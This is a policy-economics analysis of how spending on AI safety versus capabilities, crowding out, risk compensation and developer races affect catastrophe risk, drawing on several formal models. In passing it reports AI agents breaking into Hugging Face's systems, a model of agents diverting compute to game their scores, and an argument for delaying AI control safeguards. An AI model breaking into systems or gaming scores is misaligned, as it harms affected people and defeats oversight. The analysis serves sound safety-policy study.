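In the threshold model from the previous section, bringing AI forward means losing safety work, and this loss can be compared with the benefits of RLHF. If the world is still spending only $1.1 billion a year on safety just before powerful AI arrives, the loss is about $9 million for a speedup of three days, $85 million for four weeks and $170 million for eight weeks. Early RLHF research would have to be worth more than this to safety. That is easy to believe if the loss is $9 million but much less obvious if it is $170 million,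 since the whole field was spending only about $130 million a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Another commenter argued that RLHF research couldn't have done any good. If companies would have developed it anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by speeding up capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something earlier or differently still matters, and that harm has to be weighed against benefits. He is right on both points. If companies would have produced the same method two years later, safety researchers caused two extra years of both its benefits and its harms, so both s and c shrink. The sign of the net effect changes only if either the benefits or the harms would have come much sooner than the other without the safety researchers. This is a plausible worry about RLHF, because companies had a commercial reason to develop the method but less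 reason to study how it might fail with very capable systems. Safety researchers might have done better to leave the method to the companies and study its failures.

### When stronger models help safety research

Spending on capabilities can also advance safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pretraining improves accuracy and some measures of robustness and monitoring. Safety researchers can use stronger models to write code and analyse experiments, and may eventually have them do much of the research. They can also study problems in stronger models that weaker ones don't have.

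Let g be the percentage by which safety work grows when C rises by 1 percent, and let f be the percentage by which capabilities work grows when S rises by 1 percent. If e_S and e_C describe only the direct effects, then:

fall in hazard from 1 percent more S = e_S − f · e_C

rise in hazard from 1 percent more C = e_C − g · e_S

The break-even rate is the second expression divided by the first, multiplied by S/C. Suppose f is zero and g is 0.5, so that doubling capabilities funding would speed up safety research by about 41 percent. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.3, a 1 percent increase in C raises the hazard by 0.25 percent instead of 0.4 percent. Offsetting a dollar of capabilities funding then takes about 38 percent less safety funding, but capabilities funding still raises the hazard.

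For capabilities funding to lower risk, g would have to exceed e_C/e_S, which is 1.33 in this example. Stronger models would have to help safety research more than they help capabilities research by a wide enough margin. This could happen if a lack of good models were the main obstacle to safety research, but capabilities researchers can use the same models and have far more compute to run them.

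Some researchers argue that studying long-term safety problems requires advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce stronger models. Their reply is persuasive as long as outside researchers can access those models. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, but this is mainly a reason to have researchers and money ready by then, since reaching that point sooner would bring the danger forward along with the safety work.

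A safety group that trains its own model for an experiment is a much easier case. If it spends $10 million on a model for studying deception, and all of that counts as useful safety work, S rises by 0.9 percent. Even if all of it also counts as capabilities work, C rises by only 0.013 percent. The project passes the test unless e_C is more than about 68 times e_S, or unless the group publishes a technique that helps companies train much stronger models.

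## How companies, rivals and governments respond

A million dollars given to safety research adds less than a million dollars of safety work if companies stop paying for similar work. It may not reduce risk at all if developers respond by building more dangerous systems. The calculations so far have mostly left out such responses.

In this section, S covers all safety spenders, and C covers research and training but not serving customers.

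### When donors pay for work that companies would have bought

If companies cut their own safety spending by a fraction r of whatever donors add, which economists call crowding out, each donated dollar raises total safety spending, S, by only 1 − r dollars. If they cut 90 cents for each dollar donated, offsetting a given amount of capabilities funding takes ten times as much in donations as it would without crowding out.

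In September 2026, a contributor to an online forum argued that r is close to 1 for a lot of safety work. The argument has four steps:

1. Safety work earns companies money, because it protects their brands and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation.
2. A company therefore funds safety until the last dollar earns as much as the last dollar it spends on capabilities.
3. If outsiders provide some of the same work for free, another dollar of safety earns the company less than another dollar of capabilities.
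4. The company moves its own money into capabilities until the two are equal again, so the total amount of safety work stays the same.

For example, if a company wants $100 million of safety work and donors provide $20 million, the company spends only $80 million. Total safety spending doesn't rise until donors provide more than $100 million. The same applies to safety researchers who work at a company for less than the usual salary, since the company can spend the savings on capabilities.

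The fourth step is a little too strong for a company with a limited budget, because free safety work also makes the company richer. Suppose a company always puts 6 percent of its research resources into safety, as in Anthropic's one-week estimate, and counts donated work as part of those resources. A donation of $1 million then adds $60,000 to safety and $940,000 to capabilities. With S at $1.1 billion, C at $75 billion and exponents of 0.3 and 0.4, the donation still lowers the hazard, but only by about 4 percent as much as it would without crowding out. It would raise the hazard only if the company moved more than 98 cents of its own safety money to capabilities for each dollar donated, or more than 50 cents under the difference model.

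The first premise is true of only some safety work. Customers notice when a chatbot deletes their files, so companies pay to prevent it. Customers can't easily tell whether a highly capable system has hidden aims, so companies earn less from research on that question and spend less on it, which leaves less for donors to replace. The contributor makes the same exception, and thinks crowding out has done little harm so far because work relevant to extinction used to have little commercial value. The contributor expects this to change after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

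The second premise requires companies to compare the value of the last dollar spent on each side. Anthropic doesn't routinely record how much compute goes to safety, so it can't make this comparison precisely. Its managers could still cancel a project when they see that an outside group has already done it. The contributor also considers it plausible that some companies spend more on safety than is profitable. But even a company that cares about safety for its own sake might cut its safety spending if it thinks outsiders have done enough.

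Outside work can also make a company's own safety work more valuable. If an independent researcher publishes a way to defeat a model's safeguards, the company has to pay someone to repair them. Then r is negative, and the donation adds more safety work than it pays for.

A fall in companies' safety spending can also overstate the loss of safety. Suppose five companies would each have paid $1 million to build the same testing tool, but a donor pays a charity $1 million to build and publish it instead. Total safety spending falls by $4 million, but every company still has the tool. Any harm to safety comes from how the companies use the $5 million they save. If they spend it all on capabilities, total capabilities spending rises by less than 0.01 percent.

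### A provider and its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how a language model provider and the firms that use its model divide safety work. The firms might be competing travel agencies whose chatbots could embarrass them by giving bad legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can collect data to train the model to behave better.

The provider's data suit each firm less well than the firm's own, so n units of the provider's data are worth only n^ρ units of the firm's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each firm also has a target, k, at which another unit of data would cost as much as it saves. Therefore:

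firm's own investment = max(0, k − n^ρ)

total safety investment in its model = max(k, n^ρ)

Suppose k is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 2,500 units, they are worth 50 to each firm, and each firm adds 50 of its own. If the provider collects 6,400 units, they are worth 80, and each firm adds only 20. Each firm's total is 100 in both cases. The total rises above 100 only after the firms have stopped investing. For example, it is 120 if the provider collects 14,400 units.

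Tsoy emphasises that the firms' cuts never reduce the total, which is a useful reply to anyone who fears that a provider's safety work will make its customers' products less safe. But this doesn't help a donor much, because the total also doesn't rise while the firms are still investing, as the forum argument predicts.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- One provider serves identical firms that compete with each other, and it chooses its investment first.
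- The firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider invests because firms pay more for access to a safer model. (Making the provider liable as well gives similar results.)
- After the conversion, the provider's data and the firm's data are perfect substitutes.
- AI isn't so useful that a firm with access to it would drive the others out of the market.
- Accidents become steadily less likely as the parties collect more data, and none of them is catastrophic.

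The last assumption limits how far the result applies to loss of control. A travel agency bears much of the loss when its chatbot gives bad advice, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from the company responsible. Companies would therefore spend much less on preventing a catastrophe than prevention is worth to society, so donations would displace less company spending.

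In Tsoy's model, firms would cancel out a gift of finished safety work, but a donor can still increase the total by subsidizing safety data, because the firms' target k rises when data get cheaper. If the chance of an accident is inversely proportional to the amount of data, paying half the price of every unit raises the target by 41 percent. This is expensive, because the donor also pays for half of what the firms would have bought anyway. In this example, each extra unit costs the donor about 1.7 times its full price. Tsoy finds that governments can also raise safety investment by fining firms for accidents, which costs the government nothing but reduces profits and might slow the adoption of AI.

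### Preventing the accidents that lead to action

The forum contributor's second argument covers governments and the public as well as companies. Visible accidents make people more aware of the danger, so they put more effort into safety. Accidents then become rarer, awareness fades and effort falls, a cycle the contributor compares to a thermostat. A donor who pays to prevent accidents may therefore only replace effort that those accidents would have caused.

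Companies and governments can no longer be relied on to correct for failures once AI systems are able to take over, since a serious failure might then leave nobody able to respond. People who expect safety to be inadequate at that point may hope for a large but recoverable accident beforehand, because it could persuade governments to sign a treaty. On this view, preventing accidents today is slightly harmful. The contributor therefore suggests that companies hold off on some AI control techniques (safeguards meant to contain an AI system even if it has harmful aims) until systems could take over without them.

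The premise that safety work makes accidents less visible is plausible for work that stops current models from misbehaving. Evaluations, however, can do the opposite by revealing dangers that governments had not noticed, and research on methods for much more capable systems may have no effect on accidents today. The contributor recommends both evaluations and this research for these reasons, but worries that early evaluations could also catch problems before they become public.

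Another premise is that accidents make governments act. The White House accord followed the Hugging Face break-in by about two months, though it may have had other causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. The break-in was a serious warning, but it hasn't led to anything close to a treaty. A larger accident might lead to one, but the contributor admits that governments could respond late, too weakly or too strongly.

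Even if both premises are true, a project does net harm only if the lost warnings matter more than its direct benefit. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an accident that leads to a treaty, and the treaty would halve H from 0.30 to 0.15. The expected value of H is then 0.27. A project that directly lowers H by 1 percent does net harm only if it also lowers the chance of the accident by more than 1.8 percentage points, about a tenth of its original value. This could be true of a project that prevents many accidents now but from which researchers learn nothing about later systems. It is much less likely for research that remains useful as systems become more capable.

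The advice to delay safeguards also requires knowing when AI systems will become able to take over. The contributor doesn't know when that will be, and says it could be soon. A company that adds safeguards a year too early may deprive the world of a useful warning, but adding them a year too late could lead to a catastrophe. Since being late is so much worse, companies should add the safeguards early, even if the rest of the argument is right.

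### When safer systems lead developers to take more risk

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation. An AI company might likewise respond to better safety methods by releasing a more capable model than it would otherwise have risked. Unlike crowding out, this can happen even if the company has no safety spending to cut.

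Suppose outside researchers do an amount S of safety work, and a company then chooses a level of capability C. As in the ratio model, the cumulative hazard is H = C/S. Increasing capability by 1 percent raises the company's payoff by 0.1 percent if there is no catastrophe. It also raises H by 1 percent, which lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about H percent. The company therefore increases C until H reaches 0.1, however large S is.

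The table shows what happens when S doubles from 100 to 200.

| Case | Capability chosen | H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra safety work | 10 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| After, if the company doesn't respond | 10 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| After, if a shortage of chips limits C to 15 | 15 | 0.075 | 7.2% |
| After, if nothing limits C | 20 | 0.10 | 9.5% |

If a chip shortage limits C to 15, risk compensation cancels half of the fall in hazard. If nothing limits C, risk compensation cancels the entire fall, and the extra safety work results in more capable AI at the same risk.

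Safety work can even increase the risk of a catastrophe. The example assumes that the company considers having no advanced AI as bad as a catastrophe. If it considers having none much better than a catastrophe, it may build nothing while AI is very dangerous, then start building once safety work reduces the danger to a level it can accept. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. But once people were flying regularly, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines gained little from taking more risk.

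In the general model, this response has the same effect as a capabilities by-product of safety research. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.4, it cancels the benefit of safety funding if C rises by 0.75 percent for each 1 percent rise in S. For a $1 million grant, that is again about $51 million of extra capabilities spending. A response that large seems implausible for an ordinary grant, but more plausible for a safety breakthrough that persuades a company to train a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

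False confidence is worse, because the company takes more risk without any safety benefit. In the example, if the company thinks S has doubled when it hasn't, it chooses a capability of 20, which raises H to 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe to 18 percent. One participant in a discussion of risk compensation concluded that it is worth telling people when a project has reduced risk by much less than they believe. The danger of false confidence is another reason to distrust safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability.

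Markets can also offset safety work even when no company wants more risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks that only earn the agents a high score. This diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. If all the firms pay for more verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. The agents then have more reason to divert capacity, which cancels part of the benefit. In the model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still reduce the common risk.

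### Races between developers

Competing developers also have to consider how caution affects their chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between the teams, e, ranges from 0 if they don't mind who wins to 1 if they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

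Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. These effects balance when:

s = μ/(e × n)

If this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With e and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. The race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival takes more risk to stay ahead. The chance of disaster with two teams is then 67 percent.

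The model doesn't include money, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a higher μ means teams give up less of their speed to reach a given level of safety. Safety research that reduces how much precautions slow teams down can therefore raise μ. With two hostile teams, raising μ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 percent.

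Cutting capabilities funding can raise the risk of disaster. If every team in the model becomes half as capable (μ falls from 1 to 0.5), the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent, because the gaps in capability between teams shrink and skimping on safety is more likely to decide the winner. But a cut that makes one of three teams leave the race lowers the chance from 67 to 50 percent. The model leaves out time, so it doesn't include the extra safety research that people could do if every team were slower.

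The race model of Jensen and colleagues does include money. When compute gets more expensive, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. If the developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is larger than α/β, which means that the safety gained from lower performance outweighs the safety lost from buying less safety compute. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, each developer has a 75 percent chance of causing no disaster, and a price rise makes each developer halve both kinds of compute. That chance rises to 81 percent if θ is 2, but falls to about 72 percent if θ is 0.5.

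Jensen and colleagues also find that a small compute subsidy for a single developer makes a disaster more likely unless θ is low, because the developer spends part of it on racing. A very large subsidy can make a disaster almost impossible, since rivals can no longer compete and the developer can concentrate on safety. Subsidising a developer that is much more cautious than its rivals typically lowers the risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more cautious often raises it. This is a reason to doubt that buying a subscription from a slightly more careful company lowers risk. Restricting the subsidy to safety may not prevent the increase in risk, because the developer can move its own compute from safety to performance.

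Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom. According to an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), extra resources may make the race safer when there are few firms, since each can afford to spend more on both safety and speed. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist who helped develop the model, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Cutting capabilities funding by the same proportion at every firm could therefore raise risk, whereas cutting it by merging firms should lower risk.

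However, the effect of the number of firms on risk isn't settled. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), who also worked on the 2026 model, the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes firms less reckless. A funder who wants to reduce competition should therefore be much more confident that going from two firms to one would help than that going from five to four would.

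In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model with a rising safety threshold, two firms choose how fast to develop AI. Write g for the threshold's speed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Suppose the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, and profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms go at top speed. Two equal firms at the threshold then prefer to advance together at the speed of safety, not to race, if:

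yearly hazard above the threshold > (1 − g) × 0.1

Safety funding can help the firms cooperate if it makes the threshold rise faster. At a hazard of 0.04 a year, they prefer racing if the threshold rises at a rate g of 0.5, but pacing if g is 0.7. Once they are pacing, the hazard is zero, and faster safety progress gives them more capable AI sooner. But if safety funding makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, it can end the cooperation, which is a severe form of risk compensation. With g at 0.5, lowering the hazard from 0.06 to 0.04 makes the firms switch from pacing to racing, and ten years of racing carry a 33 percent chance of disaster.

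Cutting capabilities funding also helps the firms cooperate if it lowers their top speed. If that speed falls by a fifth while safety progresses as before, the limit with g at 0.5 falls from 0.05 to 0.03, so the firms prefer pacing even at a hazard of 0.04. But at intermediate hazards, firms that prefer pacing may still race because each expects the other to, and this remains possible even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can. Cooperation is also harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information, but the teams in that model choose a safety level only once and can't respond if a rival breaks an agreement.

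*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing labs, each of which gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger it creates. In the baseline, the labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held every lab to the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff, the labs would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent.

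Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent at every lab lowers the chance only from 75 to 53.6 percent. This implies an e_S of about 0.37, close to the 0.3 in earlier examples. At that elasticity, safety spending would have to grow more than 10,000-fold to match the common rule, which is impossible because safety already takes 5 percent of the compute. The comparison depends heavily on the model's inputs, many of which are assumptions or illustrative targets, but it shows how a race can make slower development much more valuable than extra safety spending.

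A lab gets much less from slowing down alone than from a joint slowdown, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In this calibration, one lab's cut in C does lead the others to cut somewhat too. UChicago Harris describes a similar response when a firm makes a convincing commitment to caution. But a lab that slows down may also make a different rival more likely to win, or become more reckless itself as it falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' positions in a simplified race affected how safely they played.

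This experiment's result is weak evidence about AI companies because it came from an exploratory analysis and because each participant's unsafe choices endangered only that participant.

### Spending that others are least likely to replace

The forum contributor recommends policy advocacy and research on how countries could verify a treaty, because companies have little commercial reason to pay for either. They also favour ambitious alignment research that would be useful only for much more capable systems. Both of their arguments support this advice, since such work doesn't replace work that companies would fund anyway, and it prevents few accidents today. But the work may not be effective, because companies might also leave a project unfunded if it is unlikely to succeed.

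Other proposals change what companies gain from winning. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which firms promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. This makes losing the race matter less, as lower enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the leader is 0.3 ahead of its closest rival, and everyone knows this. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.8, so the chance of disaster is 62.5 percent. If firms promise to donate half the prize to causes they value 60 percent as much as keeping the money, effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to 40 percent. Money spent on arranging such an agreement wouldn't replace a company's safety research, and the agreement would work only if the firms trusted the winner to pay.

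Technology companies may respond to advocacy by spending more on lobbying against it. One contributor argues that this would at least cost the companies money, that the public distrusts them, and that further lobbying has diminishing returns. A major accident could give more influence to groups that had warned about it and already had a plan.

How much company matching offsets new advocacy spending depends on whether companies match dollars or percentages. Suppose advocates spend $10 million and companies spend $100 million, and the advocates' odds of success equal the ratio of the two, as in Hirshleifer's ratio form with m at 1. The advocates then have a 9 percent chance. If both sides add $10 million, that chance rises to 15 percent. To keep it at 9 percent, the companies would have to double their spending too, adding $100 million, or ten times what the advocates added. They could easily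 afford this if a law threatened their plans, so matching could cancel the whole benefit of the advocates' extra $10 million.

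## Taking resources from capabilities or adding new ones to safety

A donor can add money to safety but can rarely take any away from capabilities. Governments and company managers can pay for more safety work, cut capabilities work, or move resources from one to the other. These options differ a lot in how much they reduce risk and who bears the cost.

In this section, S is total spending on safety from all sources, and C is spending on capabilities research and training, but not on serving customers. Within a single company, S and C are amounts of compute.

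### Additions, cuts and transfers

Suppose someone moves a small sum d from capabilities to safety. In the general model, the cumulative hazard H falls by the proportion:

e_S · (d/S) + e_C · (d/C)

The first term is the effect of the extra safety work, and the second is the effect of the cut to capabilities. If the two elasticities are equal and C = 100·S, the second term is a hundredth of the first, so the cut accounts for about 1 percent of the benefit. With the usual exponents of 0.3 and 0.4, it accounts for 1.3 percent.

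A safety researcher who persuades an AI company to move $1 million from capabilities to safety therefore reduces risk only slightly more than a foundation that gives safety a new $1 million. The main difference is that the foundation might otherwise have spent the money on something like malaria nets, while the company would have spent it on chips.

A cut to capabilities funding that adds nothing to safety has to be 100 times as large to have the same effect. Small cuts therefore do little, but a law can lower capabilities funding by much more than donors can add to safety funding. If safety funding is $1.1 billion a year, capabilities funding is $75 billion and the elasticities are equal, a rule that lowered capabilities funding by 10 percent would reduce risk about as much as an extra $120 million a year for safety.

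The cut also matters more inside a company, where the two budgets are closer in size. If safety has 5 percent of the compute and capability research has 50 percent, C is 10 times S, and the cut accounts for 1/11 of the benefit of a small transfer, or about 9 percent. A transfer of 10 percentage points triples safety compute and lowers capability research compute by a fifth, and the cut then accounts for about 17 percent of the benefit. The cut's share grows with the size of the transfer because each further point is a smaller percentage of S and a larger percentage of C.

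### One company's compute

Gan studies this choice for a single company that has already committed to its supply of compute, so extra compute for safety has to come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from customers resembles adding new money for safety, because capability research continues as before, whereas taking it from capability research shifts existing research resources to safety.

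The model covers the same stretch of AI progress as the three-lab race in the previous section, which takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The main relationships are:

speed of capability progress = productivity of the current model × √(research compute)

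monthly growth of safety knowledge = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%))

hazard = danger of the current systems and of training the next ones × e^(−safety knowledge)

value of services = √(customer compute × model quality)

Total compute doubles every six months. Research productivity and model quality both rise tenfold by the end of the period. Safety knowledge accumulates, and each unit lowers the hazard by 63 percent at every later level of capability. A year of safety work at the 5 percent share adds slightly more than one unit.

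A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months at full speed, and the company may reach no capability level more than 12 months late. The second limit represents the risk that a rival overtakes the company.

A cut in research delays progress less when compute is growing. Research capacity, the square root of research compute, doubles every 12 months if research keeps a constant share of compute. In 18 months it grows from 1 to 2^1.5, or 2.83, a gain of 1.83, and the total research done is proportional to that gain. Halving the share divides capacity by √2, so to do the same research, the company must work until capacity would have gained 1.83 × √2, or about 2.59, on the original path. That takes 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute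 didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

The table compares examples of the three changes. The figure for the research cut comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses the same equations.

| Change | Research | Safety | Customers | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 | 75% |
| Add to safety at customers' expense | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 18 | 57.7% |
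| Cut research and give the compute to customers | 25% | 5% | 70% | 22.1 | 65.9% |
| Transfer from research to safety | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 19.2 | 54.8% |

Adding about 10 points to safety reduces risk much more than taking 25 points from research. Transferring existing compute to safety reduces risk slightly more than adding new compute, even though the transfer involves slightly less compute.

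Gan's full-speed case implies that both elasticities are about a third when S and C are measured as shares of the company's compute, though he doesn't report them himself. Treating them as equal is therefore a good approximation at that starting point. But they don't measure the effects of industry-wide funding, because total compute grows the same way whatever the regulator chooses.

### Doing the safety work early

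With research still at 50 percent, the regulator can do better by varying the safety share over time. In one of Gan's schedules, safety gets 25.8 percent of compute until capability has covered 30 percent of its scale, then goes back to 5 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 52.1 percent at the same total cost to customers as the constant 14.8 percent. A twelve-stage schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety lowers it to 51 percent.

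Early safety work protects against nearly all of the later danger. Customers also lose less, because total compute is still small and the models they use are still weak. But the early phase takes up most of the calendar period, because in this model the first 30 percent of capability progress takes about 12 of the 18 months and the second half takes only three. Customers would lose nearly half of their compute for a year and then have all of it for the last six months.

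The advice to start early depends partly on the assumption that a month of safety work at a given share produces as much knowledge at the start as at the end. Gan calculates that the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute could rise only if safety productivity more than tripled over the period. The other reason to start early is that old knowledge keeps its full value in the baseline. If knowledge about weak systems became partly useless for strong ones while safety research became more productive, the best ratio might rise.

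In the baseline, the schedule matters more than the choice between customers and research. Moving from a constant safety share to twelve stages gains 6.7 percentage points, while letting the regulator cut research as well gains at most another 0.9.

### Who should give up the compute

Starting from the customer-funded allocation in the table, moving another percentage point of compute to safety removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from research than if it comes from customers. With equal elasticities, the difference would be 30 percent, because safety has 14.8 percent of compute at that stage and research has 50 percent. The extra benefit arises because taking one point from research delays the finish by about three days, during which safety knowledge grows. Slower progress also means longer exposure to state risk, but in the baseline this offsets less than a fifth of the benefit of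 the added time.

Slower research also hurts customers. They get better models later, and they may wait longer for the compute that is freed when the research finishes. At one extreme Gan considers, customers can immediately use all of the freed compute, so their share rises from 45 to 95 percent. At the other, they can't use any of it, perhaps because the data centres suit training better than serving, and their share stays at 45 percent.

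| Source of one more point for safety | Fall in H | Services lost, as a share of the 18-month total |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% |
| Research, if customers can use all of the freed compute | 0.041 | 2.1% |
| Research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.2% |

In the first extreme, the extra safety compute should therefore come from customers. Taking it from research would lower the hazard more, but not by enough to justify the larger loss of services. In the second, taking it from research lowers the hazard more and also loses fewer services. The better source changes when the customers' share after the finish is 63.5 percent.

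That threshold depends heavily on the model's other inputs. The third column of the following table shows when research is the cheaper source even if customers can use all of the freed compute. The last column shows when customers are the cheaper source even if they can use none of it.

| Input | Baseline | Research should pay | Customers should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research share of compute | 50% | above 64% | below 42% |
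| Percentage rise in research speed from 1 percent more compute | 0.5 | below 0.31 | above 0.85 |
| Productivity of safety research, compared with the baseline | 100% | no switch even at 200% | below 13.6% |
| Percentage rise in service value from 1 percent more customer compute | 0.5 | at 0.25 | at 0.75 |

The first two inputs determine how much delay a cut causes. One point is a smaller fraction of a larger research budget, so losing it slows progress less. If progress depends only weakly on compute, the company can also move research compute to safety without finishing much later, but cutting research compute is then a poor way to slow AI down.

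If safety researchers learn little each month, it is better to take compute from customers than from capabilities research, because the extra months gained by slowing research add little protection and the longer exposure to dangerous systems matters more. Below 16.3 percent of the baseline safety productivity, a point of compute taken from research removes less hazard than a point taken from customers. Taking compute from research can be better if nearly all safety learning needs time but no dedicated compute. If nine tenths of it does, it is best to move as much compute from research to customers as they can use, because slowing down helps all of the learning and extra compute helps only a tenth.

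The last input describes how quickly extra services lose their value. If customers value the first units of compute very highly and the last ones hardly at all, they lose little when a small amount is taken, but the loss soon grows as more is taken. This also explains why research should contribute once the regulator allows a large loss of services. Above a loss of about 30 percent, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking more from customers, even when customers can use all of the freed compute. If the limit is 69 percent, twelve-stage schedules that also cut research lower the chance of catastrophe to 21 percent, compared with 30 percent for those that take compute only from customers.

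Gan tentatively applies this to Anthropic and concludes that research should pay, because at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But research is only one of those uses, so its share could be below the 64 percent limit. Estimates of how customers respond to prices also support his conclusion, because they suggest that extra services lose value very quickly. However, these estimates cover only short-run responses, and customers may find many more uses for cheap AI over several years.

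### What the regulator doesn't know

A regulator may have to choose shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests constant shares under 13 sets of assumptions, including low safety productivity, knowledge that loses value, and danger that continues after the finish. In some sets, safety work also advances capabilities, with each unit of safety compute counting as a fifth of a unit of research compute. For each level of permitted service loss, he looks for one rule that stays close to the best constant shares under every set of assumptions.

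Without this spillover, the chosen rule is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best one. With it, the gap reaches 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent limit when customers can use all of the freed compute, and 4.9 points when they can use none. Little of this gap comes from the danger of the spillover itself, which raises the chance of catastrophe only from about 58 to 59 percent when the shares stay the same. Most of the gap arises because safety work that speeds up capabilities brings customers better models sooner, so a regulator who knew this could take more compute for safety without exceeding the limit on lost services.

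The rule can have a gap near zero even when AI remains dangerous. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chance of catastrophe under the rule is about 97 percent. Knowing this productivity in advance would help the regulator little, because no other constant shares within the limits would do much better.

### Where the risk levels come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions, not estimates. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which proposes regulations for the United States. The forecasters give them "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to align. Gan's 57.7 and 51 percent follow from these assumptions if his equations are right, so they shouldn't be quoted as forecasts.

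Gan derives the assumed effectiveness of safety research from the same example, though less directly. The AI Futures Project suggested a fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent under a legal limit on each company's risk. Gan treats this as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety work continues at its usual share, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces the same fall. But much of the limit's benefit could come from other measures, such as withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design. In that case, his model overstates how much research reduces risk.

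If the pause lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 50 percent, raising safety to 14.8 percent would leave that chance at 62.9 percent instead of 57.7 percent. Changing the starting probability affects the results more. If the chance starts at 25 percent, the constant share lowers it to 16.3 percent and the twelve-stage schedule lowers it to 13.8 percent. If it starts at 10 percent, they lower it to 6.3 and 5.3 percent. The choice between customers and research stays the same in all these cases because it depends on the relative cuts in hazard.

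### Proposals for a fixed share

Several people have proposed that companies devote a fixed share of their resources to safety. Whether a share is the right target depends on what happens as total compute grows. If total compute doubles every six months, a constant 5 percent share gives safety research eight times as much compute after 18 months, but capability research also gets eight times as much.

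In Gan's baseline, this growth speeds up capability research but not safety learning, which depends only on safety's share. In a variant, the part of safety learning that needs compute grows with the square root of the total. With the same 5 percent share, this lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 percent to 59 percent.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of compute to safety research, which became a much smaller share of its total compute as the company grew. A fixed amount could still be useful if safety researchers had a known set of experiments to run, but this compute was meant for an open-ended problem involving models that kept growing.

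The target that Bengio and others proposed, at least a third of research and development budgets, grows with the company. If all of that money went to safety in the sense used here, a company with Gan's starting shares would move 13.3 percentage points from research to safety, leaving research with 36.7 percent and safety with 18.3 percent. Gan doesn't test this allocation, but his equations give about a 47 percent chance of catastrophe and a delay of slightly less than two months.

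If a company spends a third of its research and development budget on safety, S is always half of C, which is enough to hold risk constant in the ratio model. But with exponents of 0.3 on S and 0.4 on C, tripling both budgets raises the hazard by 12 percent, even though the company still meets the one-third target. A company could also meet the target with less safety work by moving compute from research and development to serving customers. If research and development fell from 55 to 30 percent of compute, the required safety share would fall from 18.3 to 10 percent of compute, but capabilities research would shrink by the same proportion.

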